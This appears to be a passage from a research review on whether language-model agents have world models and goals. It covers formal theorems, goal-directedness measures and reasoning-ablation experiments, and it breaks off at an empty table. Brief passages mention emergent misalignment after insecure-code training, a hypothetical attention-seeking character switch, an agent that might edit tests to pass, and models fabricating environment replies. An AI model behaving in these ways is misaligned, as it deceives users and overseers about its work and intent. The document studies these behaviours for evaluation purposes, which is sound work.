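One of the weaker theorems Altair considered states that well-performing policies contain a model of their environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) have since proved a result of this kind in *General agents contain world models*. They present it as an answer to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can arise from sensing and reacting alone.

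Their environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ with a probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ that never changes. The agent sees the whole state and can get from any state to any other. Given a goal and the history so far, it picks an action without using chance. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences, and its depth $n$ is the number of sub-goals in the longest one. The theorem requires some competence: on goals up to depth $n$, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best chance that any policy could have. An outsider who can only ask what the agent would do can then calculate estimates $\hat P$ with

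$$\left|\hat P(s' \mid s,a) - P(s' \mid s,a)\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(s' \mid s,a)\,(1-P(s' \mid s,a))}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

By world model, Richens and colleagues mean this set of estimated probabilities.

The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose a robot works in a building where one sticky door opens on 70% of pushes, and an experimenter wants to learn this figure from the robot's choices alone. The experimenter gives the robot a goal it can meet either by pressing a red button and then pushing the door 100 times with at most $k$ openings, or by pressing a blue button and then pushing it 100 times with more than $k$ openings. The blue option is nearly certain to succeed when $k = 50$, and the red one when $k = 90$. As the experimenter raises $k$, a perfect agent switches from blue to red at $k = 70$, which gives the experimenter the 70% figure. The experimenter only needs to see which button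 the robot presses, so the robot doesn't have to push the door.

An imperfect agent may press the wrong button when $k$ is near 70, where the options are about equally good. Far from 70, pressing the wrong button would lower its success rate by more than the theorem permits. The experimenter can repeat the procedure for every state, action and outcome. Each push takes two sub-goals (push the door, then get the right result) and the button takes one, so the example has depth 201. At this depth, the formula limits the error to about 0.046 for a perfect agent and about 0.065 for one that achieves only half the best possible success rate. At greater depths, even an agent that usually fails must encode accurate probabilities.

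The planning horizon is essential. Richens and colleagues also prove that if all of an agent's goals concern only the next state, it may be impossible to infer any bounds on the probabilities from its choices, even if the agent is optimal.

They tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their trained agents failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank with depth at about the rate the formula predicts. So the result seems to hold even when agents do much worse on some goals than others, at least in a very small environment.

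*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random or see only part of the state. Agents that act partly at random have to meet a stricter standard, with $\delta$ below one half. The door example suggests why, since a robot that tosses a coin to choose between the buttons always gets at least half the best possible success rate, even if it knows nothing about the door. Cifuentes also shows that a much smaller family of goals is enough, each offering a choice between only two sequences.

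The theorem's implications are less clear for a language model that repairs code. The robot commits itself by pressing a button before it has touched the door, whereas a coding agent can usually run the tests before it decides. It may therefore succeed in an unfamiliar program without knowing beforehand how that program behaves, because it can find out as it works and add what it learns to its text. The theorem applies most directly to tasks where a wrong first move is hard to recover from.

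Even where the theorem applies, it establishes only a world model, which is much less than an optimiser. Richens and colleagues state that they prove the model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. If the robot's brain were a giant lookup table, with one row for each goal and history, the experimenter could query it in the same way and recover the same 70%. The proof uses only the agent's choices, so it cannot distinguish a table from a planner, and neither can any score computed from behaviour alone. Wentworth would presumably not count the table as an optimiser.

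The theorem also doesn't cover the agent's own goals, because the experimenter supplies every goal from outside, much as a user supplies a prompt. A system can have an excellent world model without having any goals, as a weather simulation does. The term "world model" is also ambiguous. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use it for video generators and learned simulators as well as for predictors of what an action will do.

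Still, the result is stronger than its best-known predecessor, the good regulator theorem of 1970. According to Richens and colleagues, that theorem shows only that a certain kind of ideal controller acts without randomness, though people often cite it as proof that anything that controls a system must model it. A controller that always does the same thing would also act without randomness. The new theorem at least guarantees accurate information about how the world responds to actions.

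### Searching now or having searched before

Two systems can hold the same information about the world and use it very differently. Beren Millidge, in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, separates optimisation that happens when a problem arrives from optimisation that happened earlier. A direct optimiser receives a situation $x$ and looks for the action with the highest value,

$$a^*(x) = \arg\max_a U(a,x)$$

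where $U$ is its objective. Chess programs that explore a tree of possible moves work this way. An amortised optimiser learns from a collection of situations $x_i$ with good actions $a_i$. Training finds the settings $\phi$ of a function $f_\phi$ that best reproduce them,

$$\phi^* = \arg\min_\phi \sum_i \mathrm{loss}\big(f_\phi(x_i),\,a_i\big)$$

and afterwards the system just computes $f_{\phi^*}(x)$. The word comes from accounting: the cost of finding good solutions is spread over all later uses. Unlike a lookup table, the function can also give sensible answers between its examples.

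Direct and amortised optimisers can be impossible to tell apart on familiar tasks. If a strong chess program supplied the training examples, a good amortised player will choose the same moves in similar positions, and faster. But given more time, the direct optimiser can search deeper and may find a move unlike any it has played before, while extra time doesn't change the output of a single run of the learned function. If the rules change, the direct optimiser needs only the new rules, while the learned function needs new examples unless what it learned happens to carry over. Millidge expects amortised systems to be safer overall because their behaviour should stay close to what they learned.

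Many systems combine learned responses with planning. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, planned by searching through possible moves, and used learned functions to suggest moves and judge positions. People also seem to do both, acting from habit on familiar tasks and planning when a task is new and important. It is therefore better to use these terms for parts of a system than to choose one as a label for the whole.

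For language models, the question is whether training an amortised function can produce a direct optimiser inside it. A commentary on Millidge's essay compares this to the internal optimiser described by Hubinger and colleagues. Millidge thinks a powerful direct optimiser would be difficult to fit into a single forward pass, which has a fixed length and cannot easily branch. Others doubt that anyone knows what a network needs for direct optimisation, and Ma and Sojoudi's look-ahead network shows that a few layers can at least compare routes over a short distance. Millidge thinks direct optimisation is more feasible across several passes, and he describes chain of thought as bringing out a very basic planning ability.

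His essay predates models trained to write long chains of thought, and part of it is out of date. He argues that a model trained on internet text could not write a true textbook from the year 2100, because it estimates what people in its data would write. Reinforcement learning changes what the model is trained to produce, since it rewards answers that pass a check whether or not anyone has ever written them. But it also turns repeated reasoning into habit. A model that has solved thousands of programming problems may write "first run the tests, then look at the failing function" from habit, without comparing alternatives, and the text would look just like a plan. Telling the two apart would require changing the task so that the habit fails, or examining the model's internals.

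### Network, loop or character

All of these arguments are about "the system" or "the policy", and it is unclear what that is for a language model. In Altair's terms, a policy has an internal state that it updates after each observation. Because a coding agent's weights stay fixed, its state is the text and the files of notes. The scaffold helps to update these, so it is natural to treat the whole loop as the policy.

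The choice between the loop and the network affects what a theorem would prove. Suppose a model operates an unusual machine well by consulting a manual in its working folder. An experimenter could work out how the machine behaves by questioning the loop, as with the robot and its door, but without the manual the same network might contain no information about the machine. In this case the world model belongs to the loop, and the theorem doesn't justify attributing it to the network. The loop may even fit Wentworth's description better than the network does, because it receives its goal as one piece of text and produces its plan as another, whereas nobody knows whether a network's internals are separated so clearly.

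A third candidate is a character that the model writes. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from Anthropic, starts with a model that has only learned to predict text. Suppose it has to continue a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he wants himself. The model has to work out what David would do. It resembles an author, and the goals belong to David. According to the essay, later training refines one character, the Assistant, and users of a chatbot mostly deal with that character. The essay does not present these ideas as original. The pseudonymous writer janus described language models as simulators of many characters in 2022, and Shanahan and colleagues (2023) described chatbots as playing roles.

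Some of the evidence comes from side effects of training. Models trained to write insecure code when users asked for ordinary code began to express a wish to harm people. The code doesn't mention harming people, but someone who secretly puts security holes into other people's programs is more likely to be malicious, so the training may have changed the model's estimate of who the Assistant is. When researchers kept the same code but changed the prompts so that users asked for insecure code, the broad change in character did not occur. Marks and colleagues also cite studies of network internals in which researchers injected an activation pattern that occurs when people in ordinary text are sarcastic or secretive, and the Assistant began to behave the same way.

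Weaker evidence comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5's explanation of why humans crave sugar, which refers to "our ancestors". A shallow imitator of human writing would probably use the same words, though the essay takes them as a sign that the model draws on human characters.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant character explains. At one extreme, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims. At the other, it is an agent that plays the Assistant for its own reasons, a view known as the shoggoth, after a Lovecraft monster. They also describe a case in between, in which a simple mechanism in the network would estimate whether the user is getting bored and switch to another character whenever boredom seems likely. The system as a whole would then pursue the user's attention even if none of its characters wanted it. A scaffold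 outside the network could also switch characters in this way, with the same effect.

One experiment by Marks and colleagues tests whether the Assistant's preferences also affect what the model writes in a user's voice. They gave the model an unfinished user message about a coin toss. If the coin landed heads, the user would give Claude a harmless probability problem, and if it landed tails, the user would ask for help poisoning a city's water. The message stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many versions of the test, it favoured the outcome that led to the task the Assistant preferred, while the model before its later training stayed near 50%, so the preference evidently affected more than the Assistant's own lines. Marks and colleagues think this counts against the view that the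 trained model only predicts text, but is compatible with many of the other views they discuss. The network may have acquired the preference itself, it may have learned to write stories that turn out as the Assistant would like, or the character's traits may affect everything the model writes.

They report, as evidence for the character view, that trained models usually show no stable goals outside the chat format. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without the usual markers of a conversation, it treated the request as part of a programming notebook's stored data and continued from there.

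The main objection comes from reinforcement learning. Programs have learned superhuman chess and Go from random weights, with no human characters to imitate, so reward alone can create goal-directed behaviour. Marks and colleagues expect that much more reinforcement learning could weaken their account, although they did not notice this happening during 2025, when such training grew greatly. This is their impression from working with the models, and they offer no measurement. They also say that a persona still needs a precise definition. Until it has one, it is hard to say what behaviour would refute the account, since one can invent a character to fit almost anything a model writes.

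Even if the account is right, it mainly explains where the goals come from. A network that writes a fictional chess champion's moves still has to find good ones, whether from habit, by searching within a forward pass, or by working through variations in the text. That computation limits how well the champion can play.

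## Behavioural measures of goal-directedness

Dennett's intentional stance lets us credit a system with beliefs and goals whenever that helps us predict it. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed that low temperatures make food scarce. We can use this description without studying the bear's brain, and it suggests what bears might do as the climate changes. According to Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, the intentional stance is for systems too complex to predict from their physics or design.

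The stance is not quantitative, and almost any behaviour fits some goal if the goal is strange enough. Three formal measures are meant to make the idea precise. Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind co-authored all three, but they measure quite different things.

### Predicting choices better than chance

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) start with a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how desirable it is. They then measure how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues this utility than by guessing at random. They call this measure maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

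Knowing that a mouse wants cheese does not tell us how often it will reach the cheese, because it may be clumsy. MEG therefore considers every level of success the mouse could have and, for each level, takes the most random behaviour that achieves it. This avoids assuming anything about the mouse beyond its goal and its competence. For a single choice, the resulting model picks option $d$ in situation $s$ with probability

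$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d,s])}{\sum_{d'} \exp(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d',s])}$$

where $U$ is the utility and $\beta$ sets the level of competence. At $\beta = 0$ the model chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows it chooses the best option more and more reliably. The score of the actual behaviour $\pi$ comes from the value of $\beta$ that predicts it best:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\log \pi_\beta(D \mid S) - \log \tfrac{1}{k}\right]$$

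Here $k$ is the number of options and $\log \frac{1}{k}$ is the score of a random guess. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

Suppose a mouse sees cheese on one side and can go left or right. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 90% of the time, the best model has $\beta \approx 1.1$ and also chooses the cheese 90% of the time. The score is

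$$0.9 \ln 0.9 + 0.1 \ln 0.1 - \ln 0.5 \approx 0.37 \text{ nats}$$

A mouse that goes each way half the time scores 0, because no model predicts it better than chance. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does scores $\ln 2$, about 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. Longer tasks allow higher scores because MEG adds up the evidence from every decision.

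A mouse that goes towards the cheese only 10% of the time also scores 0.37, because avoiding the cheese 90% of the time is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could make the score negative in such cases. They also prove that multiplying the utility by a constant doesn't change the score, and that a system scores 0 for a utility it cannot affect.

When nobody knows the goal, an algorithm can search a class of utility functions for the one that gives the highest goal-directedness score. MacDermott and colleagues tested this in CliffWorld, a small grid where an agent has to reach a goal square without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes blows it off course. They enlarged the goal from one square to four, scoring an optimal policy at each size. Measured against the true reward, the score dropped from 37.8 with one square to 18.9 with four. More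 policies reach an easier goal, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent is pursuing it. The score from the search stayed between 32 and 36. The policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its moves better than the reward it was optimal for.

The score depends on which outcomes the utility function covers. If it covers the system's own actions, any system that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score, for the goal of doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn against scoring a language model on the text it writes. Scoring a coding agent would require outcomes in the world, such as whether the tests pass. The calculation also requires running other policies in the same environment, and it may be infeasible when there are very many possible actions. The random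 baseline is also a problem, because almost any working command looks purposeful compared with random typing.

### How much of its ability a model uses

MEG does not separate effort from skill. A clumsy mouse that tries hard can get the same score as a skilled one that hardly cares. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's resources and capabilities for a given goal, and measure it as

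$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\bar R_{\text{actual}} - \bar R_{\text{random}}}{\bar R_{\text{able}} - \bar R_{\text{random}}}$$

Here $\bar R_{\text{actual}}$ is the model's average reward, $\bar R_{\text{random}}$ is the average for random actions, and $\bar R_{\text{able}}$ is the highest average that anything with the model's capabilities could reach. A score of 1 means the model did as well as its capabilities allow, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

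In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but the readings are noisy, with a typical error of 10%. With four blocks to choose from, a random pair averages 15 cm and the two tallest average 17 cm. Suppose, with invented results, that a model measures well enough to average 16.8 cm, but its towers average only 16.2 cm. Its score is its actual gain over a random pair divided by the gain it could have made, which is 1.2/1.8, or about 0.67. A second model measures poorly and could average only 16 cm, which it does. It scores 1, although its towers are shorter.

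To find out how tall a tower a model could build, Everitt and colleagues recorded its errors on a separate task that only required estimating the height of one block. They then ran 10,000 simulations. In each, they added some of these errors to the blocks' true heights, picked the two blocks that now seemed tallest, and calculated the true height of the tower they made. They used a similar method for the other tasks.

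| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities measured separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Find the two tallest blocks by measuring, and stack them | Estimating heights |
| Cognitive Effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers of nearly equal height | Listing arrangements, calculating their heights, picking the best |
| Plan and Execute | Do the same and build the towers, despite random slips and distracting text | The same, and building a given arrangement |
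| Combined | Do all this without knowing the heights beforehand | All of the above |

In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on tasks with three to five blocks. The models could write out reasoning before each action. The researchers also tried models trained to reason at length, but left them out because these models kept making up the environment's replies. The results therefore do not cover the type of model this report is mostly about.

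Most models fell short of their abilities, especially when they had to measure. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger job than when it was the whole job. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then started building without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. They made mistakes on Plan and Execute but still scored very high, because they built about as well there as in the separate building test. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built nearly perfectly in the separate test but did no better than the others on the full task, so they scored lower.

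Everitt and colleagues checked whether the result arose simply because models get worse as a conversation gets longer. They led the Gemini models through the subtasks one by one in a single conversation. The models generally did better than when they had to organise the same work themselves, so length can't be the main cause. The models also ranked in roughly the same order across the four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable trait, although all the tasks took place in the same world of blocks.

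Everitt and colleagues tested how encouragement affected one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, in the Information Gathering task. It built better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter, particularly with five blocks. Even with encouragement, it performed far below what its measured abilities allowed. The added sentence therefore had only a moderate effect on the model's effort, and the rest of that effort presumably came from its training.

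The measure assumes that a model does its best on the subtasks. A model that took one careless reading in both settings would get full marks, because its low effort would count as low ability. The measure also assumes that the model knows how to combine the subtasks. Everitt and colleagues report that the models nearly always did, though all of them needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best. A low score can also come from a competing goal. For example, a model trained to keep its answers short will take few measurements. The score covers only the goal in the prompt, but much of the concern about safety is about goals that nobody gave the model.

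### Changing what actions do

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define agents as systems that would act differently if their actions had different effects. They argue that good results are not enough to show that something is an agent, using the example of a rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly. The rock reduces the flow of water as well as anything designed for the purpose, but it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

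In their main example, a mouse stands on ice between two squares. It slides in the direction it chose with probability 0.75 and in the opposite direction otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

and going left with probability 0.30. If the ice changes so that the mouse slides the way it chose only 25% of the time, the two figures swap and the mouse should go left. An experimenter who changes the ice, lets the mouse learn about it over many trials and sees it switch has evidence that it chooses directions for their effects.

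The same kind of experiment can separate a goal from the means to it. If the cheese arrives wherever the mouse ends up, the mouse no longer has a reason to adapt to the ice, so its position was only a means to getting the cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn these steps into an algorithm and prove that it correctly identifies decisions and goals under certain assumptions. Two of these assumptions are demanding, namely that agents always choose optimally and that they find out about every change.

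Whether a system counts as an agent under this test depends on how much time it has to adapt. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. The thermostat together with its design process is an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning the same way. A trained policy with frozen weights is generally not an agent, but the training process is, because it would produce a different policy in a different environment.

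A language model in a loop falls between these cases. Suppose that during the calendar repair the scaffold swaps two tools, so that "save" discards an edit and "discard" saves it. The model calls "save", reads the file, finds the old code and tries the other tool. Its weights don't change. If the policy is the fixed function from text to probabilities, nothing has adapted, because the swap only changed the text that function reads. Only retraining would count as adaptation, as with the frozen policy. If the policy is the way the system uses its tools in this job, it did adapt, and the loop passes the test. A model that kept calling "save" until its developers retrained it would pass only if the system being tested included its training process.

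MacDermott and colleagues make the general criticism that the test does not determine which description to use. Kenton and colleagues distinguish ordinary variables, such as where the mouse goes, from mechanisms, such as the slipperiness of the ice, but do not define a mechanism. The algorithm can therefore find an agent in one version of a model and none in another that is essentially the same. For predicting what a deployed system will do in an unfamiliar setting, adaptation during a task seems the more useful standard, because nobody will retrain the system partway through.

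The choice of variables also affects how many agents there are. Some reinforcement learning systems have an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward each action will bring. When all the variables are included, the algorithm finds two agents, because the actor aims for a high estimate and the critic for an accurate one. If the critic's estimates are left out, it finds one agent, which aims for reward. Kenton and colleagues accept both descriptions. A network and the loop around it could also count as one agent or two, depending on the variables chosen.

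Kenton's test gives a yes-or-no result, but systems can adapt to different degrees. *Agency from a causal perspective*, a post on the Alignment Forum, proposes measuring how much performance a system loses after a change. The range of environmental changes it can handle would show how robust it is, and the range of goal changes it can handle would show how easily it can take on new tasks. In the comments on *Discovering agents*, a LessWrong post about Kenton's paper, a reader suggested calling systems that pass the test "consequentialists" rather than "agents", because most people already have their own idea of what an agent is.

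### Which goal, and who decides

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that no score of this kind can be objective. Some of their examples target the formula for MEG. If there is no cheese in the grid, every way of walking is equally good at getting it, so nothing distinguishes a mouse that wanders from one that searches. The same is true if both directions lead into a black hole. MEG handles these cases fairly well. When no choice affects the utility, every mouse scores exactly 0, which means only that its behaviour gives no evidence for the goal, though the mouse may still have it.

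It is harder to decide how precisely to describe a goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese or any food, and it may want to eat it now or keep it for later. If cheese is the only food in every test, "cheese" and "food" predict the same moves and get the same score. Likewise, a coding agent whose goal is to pass the tests and one whose goal is a correct calendar will make the same edits until one of the tests is wrong. Adding a faulty test can tell them apart, but there will always be finer distinctions that no test covers. This problem affects actual measurements. In CliffWorld, the policy that was optimal for four goal squares scored 18.9 for that goal and 35.4 for a narrower one that nobody had set. An evaluator can concentrate on the distinctions that matter, such as whether the agent would edit the tests to make them pass.

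Other agents complicate the measurement further. If two mice compete for the cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, and that depends on what the other expects the first mouse to do. Game theory can model such cases, but the calculations grow exponentially, and one has to assume beforehand whether the mice compete or cooperate.

On Dennett's account, several descriptions of a system's goals can be correct at once if each predicts well in its own context. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score based on this account measures how well a system fits a framework someone chose for it, not a property of the system alone. They doubt that examining the system's internals would help, because different mechanisms can pursue the same goal. In a small experiment, they trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to identify the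 task from a network's weights. The classifiers did no better than chance, but this may reflect their own limits, since they used raw weights and not the activations of a working network. Rajcic and Søgaard would prefer to observe agents in realistic simulations, though they admit that people may use the systems differently in future.

One reply is that the measures are useful even if their assumptions are only rules of thumb. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to this, provided researchers state the assumptions and apply the measures only where they fit. A score can also depend on a framework without being arbitrary, just as speed depends on a frame of reference but is the same for everyone who uses that frame. Two experimenters who agree on the options, outcomes and baseline should calculate the same MEG. MacDermott and colleagues describe their score as the evidence that a chosen set of variables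 provides. Comparing scores from different sets of variables is much harder to justify.

Rajcic and Søgaard also object that measures built on optimal strategies fit real agents poorly. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) makes some progress on this by modelling an agent that makes a partial plan, acts on it and then plans again. An observer who expects this kind of planning can infer a goal even from behaviour that includes backtracking or an irreversible mistake.

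### When two sets of beliefs fit the same behaviour

Even an observer who knows a system's goals exactly may be unable to predict its behaviour, because its choices also depend on its beliefs. A bear may hibernate because of the cold or because the days get shorter, and the two explanations predict the same behaviour until there is a warm winter. Bellot and colleagues calculate how much of this uncertainty remains. They assume that the system knows the true effects of its actions in the environment where people have observed it, that it always chooses what it expects to be best, and that the observers can see how much utility it gets.

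Their example is an AI system that recommends one of two treatments, here called A and B. Suppose there are five equally common types of patient, and two of the types, 40% of all patients, have healthy blood pressure. Developers now want to use the system for patients who take a second drug that gives everyone healthy blood pressure. Two world models fit all the observations so far but disagree about these patients:

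| | Good outcomes with A | Good outcomes with B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients observed so far, both world models | 40% | 60% |
| With the second drug, first world model | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug, second world model | 80% | 40% |

A system with the first world model would recommend B, and one with the second would recommend A. The system's past behaviour does not show which world model it has.

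The range of possible beliefs follows from a short calculation. Among the 40% who already had healthy blood pressure, B always worked and A worked half the time, which gives B a lead of 20 percentage points over the whole population. The second drug changes the blood pressure of the other 60%, and the system might believe that all of them would then do well only with A or only with B. Its estimate of B's lead can therefore be anything from −40 to +80 points. If healthy blood pressure had been more common, the observations would say more. Let $q$ be the share of patients who had it, and $r_A$ and $r_B$ the success rates among them. In this simple case, the theorem in the paper says that observers can be certain the system will choose B exactly when

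$$q\,(r_B - r_A) > 1 - q$$

With the same success rates, this requires $q$ to be more than two thirds. If $q$ were 80%, B's lead would have to be between 20 and 60 points, and observers could rule out A. So observers can predict a system's choices in a new setting if the conditions there were common enough in the old one.

Bellot and colleagues let the observers see the utility, so their theorem is about inferring beliefs. They also show that behaviour alone does not reveal whether a system believes its own decisions to be fair or harmless. Inferring goals has its own difficulties, as in the mazes where every door was red, and an observer who knows neither the goals nor the beliefs has even less information.

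Bellot and colleagues consider observers who can only watch a system, which is often the position of people who have to decide whether it is safe to use somewhere new. Someone who could run more tests could present the system with simulated patients who take the second drug and see what it recommends. In the robot example, the experimenter could infer the robot's beliefs about the door from its choice between two buttons because the experimenter could set it any goal.

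### One score for a table and a planner

MEG gives the same score to any two systems with the same policy, because its formula includes the probabilities of a system's choices but not how the system arrives at them. For example, suppose two mice always go towards the cheese. One uses a table with two rows (cheese on the left, go left; cheese on the right, go right). The other predicts where each move leads and picks the one that ends at the cheese. Both have a MEG score of 0.69. The score of Everitt and colleagues also doesn't depend on how a system makes its choices, because they calculate it entirely from results on the full task and the subtasks.

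The causal test can detect a table that lacks the right rows, but it cannot distinguish a complete table from a planner. If the ice starts sending mice the wrong way and both mice find out, the planner switches direction and the two-row table does not. But their policies already differ once information about the ice counts as part of the input, and a larger table, with a row for each combination of ice and cheese, would switch as well.

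A coding agent that keeps adapting to new changes is very probably computing something general, since a complete lookup table would be impossibly large. But its behaviour doesn't show whether this computation happens within a forward pass, in the text it writes or in the scaffold. MacDermott and colleagues suggest applying MEG to a network's hidden states, and a grid-world study described later combines behavioural tests with probes. A more direct approach is to remove the written reasoning and check whether the agent still adapts.

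## Experiments that remove or replace the written reasoning

The simplest way to remove a model's reasoning is to make it act before it writes anything. In the calendar repair, the model wrote that it would run all the tests and then called the tool that runs them. An experimenter could instead start the model's reply at the tool call. If the model still runs the tests, it did not need the sentence to choose that action. The experimenter could also replace the sentence with one about opening a file. If the model then opens the file, the text can change what it does. The same model can produce both results, which explains much of the apparent disagreement between recent experiments.

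### Acting straight from the prompt

*Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison at many points during the training of small open models, mostly from the Qwen3 family. It uses three environments. ALFWorld simulates household tasks in text, such as putting a cool tomato in the microwave, ScienceWorld has elementary school science tasks, and BFCL tests whether a model calls software functions correctly. In ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, the prompt includes the task, the most recent observations and actions, and the actions now available. It omits the reasoning from earlier steps, so the model can continue a plan only by reconstructing it.

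A prompt action is the action the model takes when its reply begins with the marker that normally follows the reasoning. A reasoned action is the action it takes after writing its reasoning as usual. The models learned from successful runs by GPT-5.4 in some experiments and by reinforcement learning in others.

Reasoned actions did not pull ahead of prompt actions during training, although they should have if training mainly taught the models to reason better. Both matched the correct action more and more often, at about the same rate, and they also agreed with each other more often. On tasks outside the training set, reasoned actions led to more successes throughout training, by about the same margin. Because one bad move can spoil a whole run, Liu and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 compare the two actions in the same situation. It rated the reasoned action better about as often at every stage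 of training. They checked 100 of its judgements by hand and agreed with 93.

Much of what the models learned from examples with written reasoning therefore also improved their actions when they wrote none. This fits the suggestion that training turns repeated reasoning into habit. It does not prove that actions taken without written reasoning are habits, because a forward pass can also compare a few options a few steps ahead.

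Reasoning may still be improving when the gap between prompt actions and reasoned actions stays flat. In an invented example, prompt actions go from 50% to 80% correct and reasoned actions from 60% to 90%. The gap is 10 points both times, but reasoning at first corrects a net 10 of 50 mistakes per 100 actions, and later a net 10 of 20, which are probably harder to correct. Liu and colleagues accept that their results don't show whether the models' reasoning ability improved in absolute terms.

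Their next test replaced the model's reasoning with a randomly chosen passage that led to a different action. They inserted parts of the passage, of varying length, as if the model had written them, and then made the model act. Later versions of the models stuck to the prompt action more often, especially when the inserted part was short. The models also stuck to it more often on unfamiliar kinds of task than on familiar ones.

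Liu and colleagues conclude that training tied the action more closely to the prompt. Another possibility is that the model got better at ignoring irrelevant reasoning, since a random passage may mention objects that are not in the room. Distinguishing between these explanations would require testing the model with reasoning that fits the situation but ends in the wrong action.

### Where the training signal goes

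Liu and colleagues looked for a cause in the length of the prompts. While the models wrote an action, nearly 80% of their attention went to the prompt and the rest to the reasoning. Attention also affects learning. Training changes the weights according to gradients, which measure how much a small change in each number would change the error. For an action token at position $t$ and the vector $v_i$ that attention reads from position $i$,

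$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_t}{\partial v_i} = \alpha_{t,i}\,\delta_t$$

where $\mathcal{L}_t$ is the error on the action token, $\alpha_{t,i}$ is the attention it pays to position $i$, and $\delta_t$ is the gradient at the output of the attention head. Text that receives more attention gets a larger part of the correction. When Liu and colleagues measured the gradients directly, the prompt's share was between 73% and 85%, depending on the model and the environment.

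These shares are totals, so a long prompt can have a large share even if each of its tokens gets little attention. Suppose the prompt has 900 tokens and the reasoning has 100. If 80% of the attention goes to the prompt, each reasoning token still gets, on average, more than twice as much as each prompt token. Liu and colleagues argue that length does not fully explain the shares, because more than half of the positions with the highest attention were also in the prompt. But in this example, 90% of randomly chosen positions would be in the prompt. Tasks with short prompts provide better support. On three sets of mathematics, medical and science questions, agreement between prompt answers and reasoned answers did not increase during training.

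The diagnosis suggests a change to the training. In a random 30% of the examples, the algorithm ignores the action and adjusts the weights only to reproduce the reasoning:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cot}} = -\sum_t M(t)\,\log p_\theta(y_t \mid p, y_{<t})$$

Here $p$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ of the reply, and $M(t)$ is 1 for reasoning tokens and 0 for all other tokens. The model still learns to act from the other 70% of the examples.

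With reinforcement learning, this change raised scores on unfamiliar tasks by 0.02 to 0.08, on a scale from 0 to 1, for both model sizes in all three environments. The smaller model rose from 0.44 to 0.52 in ALFWorld. Gains on familiar tasks were at most 0.04. In the version that learned from examples, the lead of reasoned actions generally grew in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, though not consistently in BFCL, and the models no longer became more resistant to replaced reasoning during training. The exact fraction of actions ignored seems to matter little. In ALFWorld, the 8-billion-weight model scored 0.55 with ordinary training from examples, and between 0.60 and 0.63 when the algorithm ignored anywhere from 10% to 70% of the actions.

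This experiment is the paper's best evidence that the route from prompt to action matters, because changing the training produced the predicted result. It also shows that the people who train an agent can partly control how much it relies on its written reasoning.

### Wrong words before the action

Two studies altered models' reasoning without changing their weights. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, studied models that take in camera images and text and produce actions. Their main model is a driving model that gives a direction command in one task and outputs points along a path to a target in another. Trinh, Akhtar and Azam (2026), in *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword*, studied DeepThinkVLA, a model that controls a simulated robot arm and writes a short plan before it moves.

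| Task | What replaced the reasoning | Result with normal reasoning | Result after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
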